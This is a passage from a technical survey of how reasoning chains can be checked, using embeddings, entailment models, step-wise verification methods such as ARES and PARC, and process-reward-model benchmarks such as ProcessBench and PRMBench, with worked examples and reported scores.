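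Most of these queries involved one or two visible objects, although the method also did well with three. Its task is easier than checking whether a reasoning step is valid. An image either contains a person or does not, and the program only has to combine such facts. A conclusion follows from two documents only if it is true in every situation where both documents are true. A system for checking chains could use the same division of labour, with the encoder supplying evidence about single concepts and a separate program applying "not", "and" and "or".

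### Embedding whole arguments

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, go further and define the embedding by logic from the start. They treat an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them, with no contradictory or unnecessary premises. The similarity of two arguments is

similarity = σ × (overlap of premises) + (1 − σ) × (overlap of consequences)

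where σ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the premises. Each overlap is a Jaccard index, but of premises or consequences instead of words. Premises count as shared if they are logically equivalent, however they are worded.

In their example, one argument has three premises and the conclusion that Susan is the shortest sibling. Another has five premises and the conclusion that she is the shortest sibling and the only one with blond hair. The premise "John is Susan's brother" in the first argument matches "Susan is John's sister" in the second. All three premises of the first argument have a match, so the premise overlap is 3/5.

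To compare the conclusions, the method lists what each one implies. The first conclusion implies only itself. The second implies each of its two parts, both parts together, and the weaker claim that at least one is true. They share one consequence out of four, so the overlap is 1/4. If σ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.425.

Heldring and Torres prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when two arguments have equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions. They also prove that this similarity is a positive semidefinite kernel, so there are vectors whose dot products equal the similarities. Arguments that differ logically get different vectors, so on this definition the embedding loses no logical information.

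None of this tests whether an argument is valid, because the definition covers only valid arguments. A user would have to know that an argument was valid before embedding it, and the sponge chain cannot be embedded. The measure is also symmetric, and it compares one argument with another, not an argument's premises with its conclusion.

The proofs also begin only after language models have translated the text into logic. The models extract the premises and conclusion, rewrite the conclusion as separate logical clauses, and judge whether pairs of clauses entail each other. Some of these judgements are loose. In one example, the claim that forced vaccination violates people's convictions counts as equivalent to the claim that bodily autonomy is fundamental to freedom, though a reader could easily accept one and reject the other.

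The paper's appendix gives further evidence of loose judgements. Strict equivalence is transitive, so if every judgement were correct, all the clauses in a long chain of equivalents would mean the same thing. When Heldring and Torres linked equivalent clauses across their whole collection, most of the links fell into four huge groups, which put together clauses that were not directly close in meaning. To restore the guarantee of valid vectors, they used the pattern of links to split these groups into sets of no more than 20. The version in their main experiment avoids the problem by judging equivalence separately for each pair of arguments, but the proof does not apply to that version.

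The experiment used five kinds of classifier to sort 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies into two classes. Logical embeddings had F1 scores of 0.842 to 0.884 and beat OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which scored 0.780 to 0.872, with every classifier. The version that keeps the guarantee scored 0.829 to 0.853, and it scored lower than OpenAI's embeddings with two of the five classifiers. The results suggest that breaking arguments into clauses helps a program classify them, but the experiment did not test whether a program could tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

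### How a model's state moves between steps

The vectors so far describe where a text lies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, look instead at how a language model's internal state moves as it reads an argument. After each step, they record a vector for the whole text up to that point. They call the change from one vector to the next the velocity:

velocity at step t = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

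They also measure curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three points on the path. At a sharp turn the circle is small, so the curvature is high.

The data set repeats the same logical forms across different topics and languages, so two texts can have the same form but different topics, like the earlier arguments about lawyers and kettles, or the same topic but different forms. In models from the Qwen and Llama families, the positions grouped mainly by topic. Velocity and curvature, however, were more alike for two texts with the same logical form, even across topics and languages, than for two texts on the same topic with different forms.

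Subtraction may explain much of this, because subtracting one state from the next cancels out whatever stays the same throughout a text, such as its topic. Suppose the states for the lawyer argument are (9, 1), (9, 3) and (10, 3), and those for the kettle argument are (1, 8), (1, 10) and (2, 10). The starting positions have a cosine of only 0.23, but both paths move by (0, 2) and then by (1, 0), so their velocities are identical.

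Zhou and colleagues' method differs from consecutive similarity in two ways. The vector for each step depends on everything before it, so the proof that a reversed chain gets the same score does not apply. They also compare the direction of a movement in one text with its direction in another, whereas consecutive similarity reflects only how far apart neighbouring vectors in a chain are. Marín found no detectable difference in step length between valid and invalid chains, but that leaves open whether direction contains more information.

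As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps. The positions stayed similar, but the similarity in velocity and curvature fell sharply. They take this as evidence that the models have learned logical structure, and as a challenge to the view that language models only repeat patterns in text.

The shuffle does not settle that question, because it also changes where each type of sentence appears. Two texts with the same skeleton may both state a fact, then a conditional, then a conclusion. If velocity reflected only the type of sentence just added, it would match between those texts and stop matching after a shuffle. Using several languages rules out shared vocabulary as the explanation, but not shared sentence types. A stronger control would keep the sentence types but make the inference invalid, for example by changing "all" to "some of".

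Even if velocity tracks logical form, it would not show that an argument is valid, because invalid arguments have a form too, and two arguments with the same fallacy could move in similar ways. A checker built on this finding would require reference arguments known to be valid, and evidence that small changes that break an inference also change the path. The work is a good reason to study internal states further, but it does not yet provide a test of whether a single chain is logical.

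### A limit set by the number of dimensions

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at least for search, the number of dimensions in the vectors sets a limit that training cannot remove. If a search returns the k highest-scoring documents, the number of dimensions restricts how many different sets of k documents queries can produce.

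For example, suppose four documents are embedded as vectors with two numbers and length 1, so that they lie on a circle. If each query returns the two documents with the highest cosine similarity to it, those two are always neighbours on the circle. Only four of the six possible pairs are neighbours, so no query can return either pair of opposites. With ten documents, queries can return at most 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Moving the documents around the circle changes which pairs can be returned but not how many.

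With more dimensions, an embedding model can return more of the possible sets of documents, but the number of possible sets also grows quickly with the collection. Weller and colleagues tested this with LIMIT, a data set of very simple queries, and even the best embedding models failed on it. The limit therefore affects simple questions as well as contrived or difficult ones.

A program that gathers evidence may therefore be unable to retrieve some sets of premises in a single query, even if a conclusion needs exactly those documents. It could still find them by using several queries or a second model that reads more candidates.

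The limit concerns which sets of documents a search can return from a collection, so it does not prove that vectors cannot represent entailment between two given texts. It also does not apply to a model that processes premises and conclusion together, because such a model does not have to compress each text into one vector before comparing them. Even if longer vectors allowed a search to return every set of documents, the program would still have to determine whether the documents in a set support the conclusion.

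## Can entailment models check a conclusion drawn from several documents?

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis as one input, separated by a marker, and estimates how likely it is that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model's vector for each word in the hypothesis can depend on every word in the premise. If the premise is "Fido is a spaniel" and the hypothesis is "Fido is a dog", the vector for "dog" can reflect that the premise mentions a spaniel.

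The last layer of the network produces one number for each label, and a formula turns the three numbers into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(e) / [exp(e) + exp(c) + exp(n)]

where e, c and n are the numbers for entailment, contradiction and neither. If they are 3, 0 and 1 for the Fido step, the probability of entailment is 0.84. Reversing the step gives the network a different input, and the numbers might then be 0, 0 and 2, which makes the probability 0.11. A cosine has to be the same in both directions, and an entailment score does not. That removes the symmetry problem, but the model still has to learn to use the order. Deng's classifier also used a joint reading of two sentences, and its score hardly changed when they swapped places.

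The premise can also contain more than one document. A program can put both forest-fire facts in the premise and the conclusion in the hypothesis. This compares the conclusion with both facts together, which consecutive similarity never does. But many programs still give an entailment model one document at a time.

### Why single passages fail

A HotpotQA question asks what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. Answering it takes two passages, which *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) prints in shortened form. One describes the film, a 1945 comedy starring Shirley Temple as Corliss Archer. The other describes Shirley Temple Black, an actress who later became US ambassador to Ghana and Czechoslovakia and the US government's Chief of Protocol.

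The hypothesis that the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* served as Chief of Protocol needs evidence from two passages. The film passage names the woman but mentions no government position, and the Temple passage gives the position but, in the shortened version, does not mention Corliss Archer. Neither passage entails the hypothesis alone, so a perfect entailment model should reject both. A program that discards every rejected passage would lose all the evidence for a correct answer.

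Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured how often this matters, using 500 questions from each of three multi-hop collections. For each question, he scored 10 or 20 passages, of which two to four were necessary. Rules turned each question into a statement for the entailment model to test. For example, "Who directed *Inception*?" became "a person directed *Inception*". A second version of the statement included the right answer, which a real program would not have. For comparison, Kumar ran the same test on SQuAD, where each question needs only one passage. The table gives the AUC for separating necessary passages from the others.

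| Collection | Cosine similarity to the question | Entailment, answer left out | Entailment, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.807 | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| MuSiQue | 0.762 | 0.560 | 0.632 |
| SQuAD (one passage needed) | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.951 |

The entailment model was excellent at checking answers that needed only one passage, but poor when they needed several. Supplying the answer helped only a little, so better guesses at the answer would not fix the problem. Changing the threshold would not fix it either, because even when Kumar set it at an entailment probability of 0.10, the model rejected about 84 per cent of the HotpotQA passages that contained the answer.

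Cosine similarity did better than per-passage entailment at finding relevant passages on every multi-hop collection. This task favours similarity because a passage can be relevant without being sufficient. The cosines compare the question with a passage, not one document with the next. On MuSiQue, similarity's AUC fell as questions needed more passages, from 0.819 for two-hop questions to 0.677 for four-hop ones. Similarity was best at finding passages about something the question names. On HotpotQA questions like the one about *Kiss and Tell*, its AUC was 0.927 for passages that supply the link and 0.796 for passages that contain the answer.

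Giving the entailment model both necessary passages at once largely solved the problem. On HotpotQA, with the answer supplied, the AUC rose from 0.664 for single passages to 0.881 for pairs. Length does not explain the rise, as the average entailment probabilities in a test on 200 questions show:

| Premise | Average length | Average probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Both necessary passages | 148 words | 0.540 |
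| One necessary passage and one other | 172 words | 0.127 |
| Two other passages | 198 words | 0.025 |

The middle row is the most relevant to checking a chain. Half of the evidence is present and the subject is right, but the model usually does not classify the conclusion as supported. A chain can score well on consecutive similarity in the same situation.

Despite the good AUC for pairs, a program that had to choose the best pair from the top five passages, without knowing the answer, chose the right pair only 44.4 per cent of the time. Kumar also measured the effect on a small language model that answered the questions. The model answered 47.0 per cent of the HotpotQA questions exactly right with all five passages, 33.6 per cent with the per-passage entailment filter, and 44.4 per cent with the program's chosen pair. The difference between using the chosen pair and using all five passages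 was not significant. With only the two necessary passages, the model answered 55.0 per cent exactly right, so better selection would help, but neither entailment method improved the answers.

### Asking about one link at a time

The alternative to combining passages is to test each one against a smaller claim. The question about *Kiss and Tell* splits into who played Corliss Archer in the film and which government position Shirley Temple held. The second part becomes the hypothesis "Shirley Temple held a government position", which the Temple passage entails on its own.

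MuSiQue includes sub-questions of this kind, and Kumar used them to test whether the entailment model could find the passage that supports a later hop. With the original question, the AUC was 0.546, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the right sub-question, it was 0.840 and varied little with the number of hops. Adding the sub-question's answer raised it to 0.936.

The 0.840 is a ceiling, because people who knew the chain wrote the sub-questions and included the correct answers to the earlier hops. When the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-question from the original question and the most similar passage, the AUC was 0.637, less than a third of the way from the original question's score to the ceiling. When the model had only the original question to work from, the AUC was 0.533, no better than using that question itself. The automatic version worked only for two-hop questions,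 where the AUC was 0.710, compared with about 0.56 for three or four hops. Kumar's prompt asked for only one follow-up question, so generating several in turn might work better.

Some of the gain may come from using sub-questions rather than from entailment. The sub-question contains the name "Shirley Temple", which the original question does not, and the name would also help a search by cosine similarity. Kang and Li's program improved by finding evidence for small questions one at a time, without using an entailment model for the search. Kumar does not report how well cosine similarity does with the sub-questions, so we cannot tell how much the entailment model adds.

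Kumar's experiments also concern choosing evidence for true conclusions. They don't test whether the model rejects a wrong answer, such as Secretary of State, when it is paired with the right passages. A reasoning checker must also be able to reject such answers.

### Trees instead of chains

To check a step, a program has to know which texts the step relies on. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection that records this for 1,840 explanations of answers to school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total. Trained annotators spent about 600 hours writing the explanations. Each step lists its premises, usually two, and its conclusion can be a premise of another step. For example, one step combines the premises that light reflects off a reflective object and that a mirror is a reflective object, and concludes that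 light reflects off a mirror.

The result is a tree with the final conclusion at its root. For the earlier argument with statements A to E, the two steps to check are whether A and B together entail C, and whether C and D together entail E.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained a language model to write such trees. Given exactly the right facts, it produced a tree that fully matched the annotators' version for 35.3 per cent of the questions. The figure was 25.6 per cent with irrelevant facts mixed in, and 2.9 per cent when the program had to search a large collection for the facts. These figures underestimate the trees' quality, because a valid explanation can have more than one structure. People who judged a sample of 50 trees from the easiest task accepted 58 per cent.

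In one of the failures, the model selected the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, it combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the one inside. This is the opposite of the right answer, even though the premises and conclusion share nearly all their words.

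Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees. Among the invalid steps, 47 per cent used information that was missing from the step's own premises but available elsewhere in the input. A checker can distinguish this fault from a worse one by testing the step twice. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which translates arguments into logic, tests a step against the premises the writer cited and, if the step fails, against all the original premises. For example, a step that concludes LG34 is discounted but cites only "LG34 is a lab monitor" fails the first test. It passes the second because the original premises include "every lab monitor is discounted", so the fault is a missing citation. If a step fails both tests, either it has a more serious problem or the translation is wrong.

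### Entailment within a step, contradiction between steps

Most reasoning chains do not have their premises marked. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) recovers some of them from the grammar of each step. It splits a sentence into separate claims and treats one as the conclusion and the rest as its premises. For example, one machine-written step has the premises that the moon is a moon and that Earth is a planet, and the conclusion that both are planets, which does not follow.

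An entailment model then makes two checks. Within the step, it estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. Between steps, it looks for contradictions:

score = 1 − (highest probability that any earlier conclusion or source sentence contradicts this one)

The chain's score on each check is that of its worst step.

On damaged EntailmentBank chains, the entailment check detected invented content with an AUC of about 0.86. The contradiction check reached only 0.57, because an invented claim often doesn't contradict anything. Both checks detected negated steps well, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95.

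On test data with planted errors, ReCEval reached about 0.95 for invented content, 0.94 for negation and 0.70 for swapped information, using its best correctness score for each type of error. The best scores from ROSCOE, the baseline, reached 0.81, 0.91 and 0.61. As with ROSCOE, results were much weaker on errors that language models had made without prompting and people had marked. For errors of logic, the AUC was about 0.63 on school mathematics and 0.58 on questions about paragraphs of text, only 0.02 to 0.03 above ROSCOE. Results on planted errors are therefore a poor predictor of how well the method would do on real chains.

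Errors also depend on how the program divides each step into claims. When Prasad and colleagues used the annotators' divisions instead, the AUC for detecting invented content rose from 0.86 to 0.95. The entailment check uses only premises from the same step, and the check across steps tests only for contradiction, so no part of the method tests whether a conclusion follows from two earlier steps together.

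*LCoT-GV* (2026) tries to recover those links across the whole chain of a long machine-written solution. It uses an entailment model to connect the steps and marks each link as entailment or contradiction. A second network then learns from the links and the steps' embeddings which steps are correct. The embeddings describe what each step is about, and the program does not have to treat their closeness as a sign of validity.

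### When a good step has a bad premise

One mistake early in a chain can make later steps hard to judge. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with algebra. A problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the solution copies the fraction as 3/5. It then multiplies out incorrectly, getting 5x = 9x − 20 instead of 5x = 9x − 21, and concludes that x = 5. This conclusion follows from the previous line, but the correct answer to the original problem is 14.

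In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use the term "accumulation error" for a step that seems correct but relies on an incorrect one. Their method, PARC, asks a language model to identify each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. This resembles Bolzano's exact deducibility, in which no premise is superfluous. The model then checks each step on its own for mathematical errors, and against only its premises for logical errors. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks the accumulation errors.

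Llama 3.1 70B found more errors when it was given fewer steps. In school mathematics solutions that ended in a wrong answer, it recognised 12 per cent of accumulation errors when given everything up to the current step, and 58 per cent with PARC. For other errors, the figure rose from 61 to 75 per cent. However, PARC also led to more false alarms, as the share of correct steps recognised as correct fell from 97 to 89 per cent.

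The method depends on finding the premises. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97 per cent of them. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B found 82 per cent on the competition problems in MATH, but about half of the steps it listed as premises were not premises. Its average accuracy on those problems fell from 60 to 55 per cent when it used the premises it had listed. The reference labels came from another language model, o1-preview. But the authors checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with only four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

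### Keeping a claim only as often as it deserves

PARC treats each step as either correct or incorrect. The method that You and colleagues propose, ARES, lets a step be doubtful and carries the doubt forward. It starts with base claims, which are the facts given in the problem or documents, and derived claims, which are the steps to check. It also needs an entailment model that returns a probability. The algorithm works as follows:

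1. Put the base claims in the set of premises. If some are uncertain, include each with its own given probability.
2. Ask the entailment model how probable it is that the current set entails the first derived claim. Record that probability.
3. Add the claim to the set with that same probability, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Do the same for the next derived claim, using only the premises now in the set, and continue to the end of the chain.
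5. Repeat the whole process many times. The score of each claim is the average of its recorded probabilities.

Suppose the base claims entail the first step with probability 0.8. The second step has a probability of 0.9 if the first is in the set and 0.1 if it is not. The first step will be in the set in about 80 per cent of the runs, so the second gets a score of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A method that took the first step for granted would give the second 0.9.

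ARES comes with a guarantee about the number of runs. For a chain with m derived claims, the estimated scores are all within ε of their true averages, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of runs is at least

ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, this comes to 265 runs. The program can reuse answers when the same premises recur, and in practice it needed 3 to 31 per cent of the theoretical number of samples.

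The guarantee covers only the sampling, although the paper describes this as certifying soundness. The "true average" is what the entailment model would give over infinitely many runs, and the model may be wrong. If it gives the sponge conclusion a probability of 1, every run will agree and the score will be exactly 1. ARES therefore cannot certify a chain as logically coherent unless someone also knows the entailment model's error rate.

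The experiments used general language models as the entailment model, and the table shows results with GPT-4o-mini. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a method cannot do well by ignoring the rarer kind of step.

| Collection | ARES | Each step against all earlier claims | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
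| Recipes with a missing ingredient or action | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
| DeltaBench (long machine-written solutions) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |

ARES performed best on ClaimTrees, where its macro-F1 stayed at 0.89 or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. In one example, a chain uses a nonexistent rule to derive SG from AZ, then a real rule to derive C6 from SG. The method that accepted all earlier claims gave the last step a score of 1 because it counted SG as a premise. ARES had discarded SG, so it gave the step a score of 0.

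You et al. designed that collection, and the recipes, to contain errors that spread. On the other two collections, ARES scored about the same as the best alternative. You et al. attribute this to errors spreading less often there and to labels that do not always record the spread. The choice of model mattered more than the sampling. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the DeltaBench score dropped to 0.498 because the model tended to accept whatever step came next.

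### False facts and faulty logic

A chain can also fail because a document it relies on is wrong. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a collection that separates this kind of failure from faulty inference. It contains 1,002 answers from three language models, with 3,360 steps in all. Annotators decided whether each step stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against Wikipedia passages (attribution) and inferences against the earlier steps (logic).

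In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The answer gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is false, but the conclusion follows from the figures given, so the argument is valid but unsound. It would be a logical error to give the true figures and still conclude that Texas has more people.

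About 77 per cent of the answers contained at least one factual step that the passages did not fully support, and 18.5 per cent contained an error of logic. The first figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because 21 of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true. Some of these lacked support because the search had found the wrong passage, and others because the reader needed extra knowledge, such as what "ACM" stands for.

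They then tested how well different models could reproduce the annotators' labels, again with macro-F1.

| Model | Does the passage support the fact? | Does the step follow from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |

The entailment model was the best at checking facts but the worst at checking logic. It scored 47.3 on logic, barely above the score of about 45 that a program would get by calling every inference correct. Its training is probably one reason. Dalvi and colleagues point out that in most entailment collections, a single sentence supports the hypothesis, typically because the hypothesis paraphrases it. Such examples help a model learn to compare a fact with a passage, but give it little practice at combining three earlier steps.

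These results favour using small entailment models for attribution. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports a similar finding for a smaller one, DeBERTa-v3-large, which agreed with people on 84 per cent of 56 pairs of claims and evidence, the same rate as a large general model. With so few pairs, the true figure for either model could be from about 72 to 91 per cent.

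The models in REVEAL are now old, and its annotators often disagreed. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18 per cent of answers with the least agreement, so the table covers the clearer cases. The language models also wrote their answers from memory, and the researchers looked for evidence afterwards. *GRACE* (2026), a newer collection, gives the model its documents first, so a step cannot appear unsupported merely because a later search missed the evidence. Its labels also distinguish mistakes in inference from mistakes in using the documents.

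### Unstated premises

Many good reasoning steps rely on unstated facts. One tree that Dalvi and colleagues examined was meant to explain why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, but it left out the fact that mosquitoes feed on animal blood. Without that fact, the step from animals to food does not follow. A strict checker would reject the step, though most readers would supply the fact without noticing.

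Entailment models often supply missing background facts, because they build on language models that have absorbed a lot of general knowledge. Prasad and colleagues rely on this, but warn that their scores may not suit inferences that need much unstated knowledge. The model's general knowledge also makes a high score ambiguous, since the score may reflect support from the documents or what the model learned about the conclusion in training. The sponge chain has a true conclusion but bad reasoning, so the check fails if the chain scores highly only because of that training. A tester could replace "sponges" with an invented animal and see whether the score changes.

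### Shortcuts in the training data

An entailment model can also get the right label without comparing the texts. To build SNLI, a standard training collection, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier could predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone. Workers who needed a contradiction, for example, often wrote a sentence with "not" or "nobody", so those words helped predict the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) looked for the same fault in a range of collections.

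Having language models write the data has not solved this. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses was right 72 per cent of the time on SNLI and 88 per cent on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same patterns as the crowd workers', but in a stronger form. The method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight during training to examples that can be solved from the hypothesis alone. This helped only partly, cutting the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.9 to 45.0 per cent.

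These studies show that the shortcut is available, but not how much a given model uses it. A model that does use it could wrongly reject the earlier argument about who signed the letter. That argument is valid, but its conclusion, that Ana was not at the meeting, contains "not", one of the words that most strongly suggest a contradiction. Such shortcuts may partly explain why off-the-shelf entailment models had such uneven results when they replaced cosine similarity in Frias's and Sinha's tests.

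Phrasing affects the results even when the content stays the same. An early version of Kumar's test rewrote each sub-question as "The answer of [question] is something". This lowered the AUC from 0.840 to 0.779 because the model had learned from plain statements about the world.

### What a reader would conclude

Even a perfectly accurate model that used no shortcuts would reproduce its annotators' idea of entailment. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) quotes an early definition, which requires only that a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Researchers kept this kind of common-sense standard largely because untrained annotators can apply it.

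Some steps that meet the standard are not logically valid. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) discusses an example with the premise that airlines saw their costs grow and the hypothesis that they reported it. Annotators accept the pair, but a company can see its costs grow without reporting it. EntailmentBank has a similar step, which concludes that an animal's shell is hard for protection because the shell is usually hard and something hard can be used for protection. These premises show that a shell could be used for protection, but not that protection is the purpose of its hardness.

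This leniency is reasonable for ordinary explanations, because a checker that rejected every such step would reject nearly everything people write. But it means that a score measures how likely a conclusion is given the premises, not whether the premises entail it. In an example from You and colleagues, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets. A model might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run, although the premises do not strictly entail this, since she could be about to walk the dog. A claim that is merely likely can therefore enter ARES's set of premises and support the next one as if it had been proved.

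## Can language models judge reasoning step by step?

ARES asked a general language model about one claim at a time. Other researchers give a language model the whole problem and solution and ask it to find mistakes.

Language models can judge reasoning step by step in two ways. One is to prompt a general model to name the first wrong step, or to report that there is none. The model can write out its own reasoning before it decides. The other is to use a process reward model, which developers train on labelled steps to score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. A user can then combine the step scores into a score for the whole chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product of the scores for some models and the minimum for others. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.32 and the minimum is 0.4. Similarities between consecutive documents can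 be combined in the same ways, but a process reward model's scores are meant to measure whether each step is correct.

### Where the step labels come from

People supply some of the labels. The best-known collection is PRM800K, in which annotators marked the steps of machine-written solutions to MATH problems. Marking is slow, and even experts disagree. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and added up to two more until three agreed. It still had to discard about 30 per cent of the solutions. The first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set of problems. Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes some of the hardest cases.

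The other source is sampling, as in the process reward model Math-Shepherd. A program stops a solution after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. Nobody has to read the step, but the label measures how often a model reaches the right answer from there, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a high label if the continuations repair or ignore the mistake, and a correct step can get a low one if the model is too weak to finish the problem. The sponge chain would do well under this method because it ends with the right answer.

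Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct final answers contained an error in their steps. The rate was 3.5 per cent on school mathematics, 18.8 per cent on MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent on two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems.

Models seem to judge reasoning better when they are trained on human labels. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 on their test, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, although the two started from different language models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained several models under the same conditions, and the one trained on unchecked machine-made labels did very badly on the same test.

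### ProcessBench and PRMBench

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, and a judge must find the earliest error in each or report that there is none. In one problem, the solver must find an angle n between 0 and 180 degrees whose cosine equals that of 568 degrees. The judge must identify the step where the solution, after correctly reducing 568 to 208 degrees, uses the false rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ).

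The score, called F1 here, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on correct ones, so a judge that always reported no error would score 0. On the hardest set, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 90.5 per cent of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 28.2 per cent of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 43.0, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 59.

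In the first results, from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. Both scored higher than the best process reward model, which averaged 56.5. Zheng and colleagues think the prompted models had an advantage because they could reason at length before answering.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge each step of a solution. GPT-4o altered correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce errors such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. The best models scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. Part of the score is for detecting redundant steps, which are a flaw in style, not logic.

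The models also had a strong tendency to approve steps. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, identified 95.5 per cent of correct steps but only 21.2 per cent of wrong ones. For Gemini 2.0 Thinking, which shared the top score, the figures were 89.0 and 49.8 per cent.

### What the newer results add

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a judge whose input includes its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later steps. Later steps can show that an odd-looking step was a deliberate detour, although they don't affect whether that step follows from its premises. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on *ProcessBench* and 74.6 on *PRMBench*.

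*ProcessBench* therefore still distinguishes between trained judges, whose scores in that comparison range from under 30 to 76. It is less clear whether it still distinguishes between the strongest general models, because Zhang and colleagues include none released in 2026, and their highest score is still o1-mini's 87.9. The school mathematics part leaves little room for improvement, since o1-mini already scored 93.2 there.

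Models have more room to improve on *PRMBench* before they reach the human score, but training data can distort its rankings. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K because *PRMBench* was built from that dataset. Zhang and colleagues used PRM800K examples in their second stage of training, but that stage raised the smaller version's score by only one point, from 72.9 to 73.9, so overlap from that stage explains little of the lead. The first stage is a bigger concern because it taught the model to find planted errors, which *PRMBench* also tests.

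Scores were lower on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* scored 37.3 at finding the first error, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored 69.7. The marking standard was also stricter, since a step also had to justify any result it used.

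*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of 888 machine-written proofs from university mathematics. Experts had marked the errors, and another language model checked whether each judge gave the right reason for its verdict. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
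|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

If half the proofs were valid, about 75 per cent of those GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, and about 61 per cent of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an earlier judge had wavered, so these models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, and newer models may do better on proofs like these. But the rates are too low for either model's acceptance to certify a proof of this kind.

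### Reasoning across documents

Most step labels come from mathematics, where the premises are few and explicit. A chain of documents can also fail because a search returned the wrong page or the model misread a page. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps by models that used search engines and other tools. A quarter of the 1,000 runs answered HotpotQA questions, and 14 per cent of the steps in those runs were wrong even when the final answer was right.

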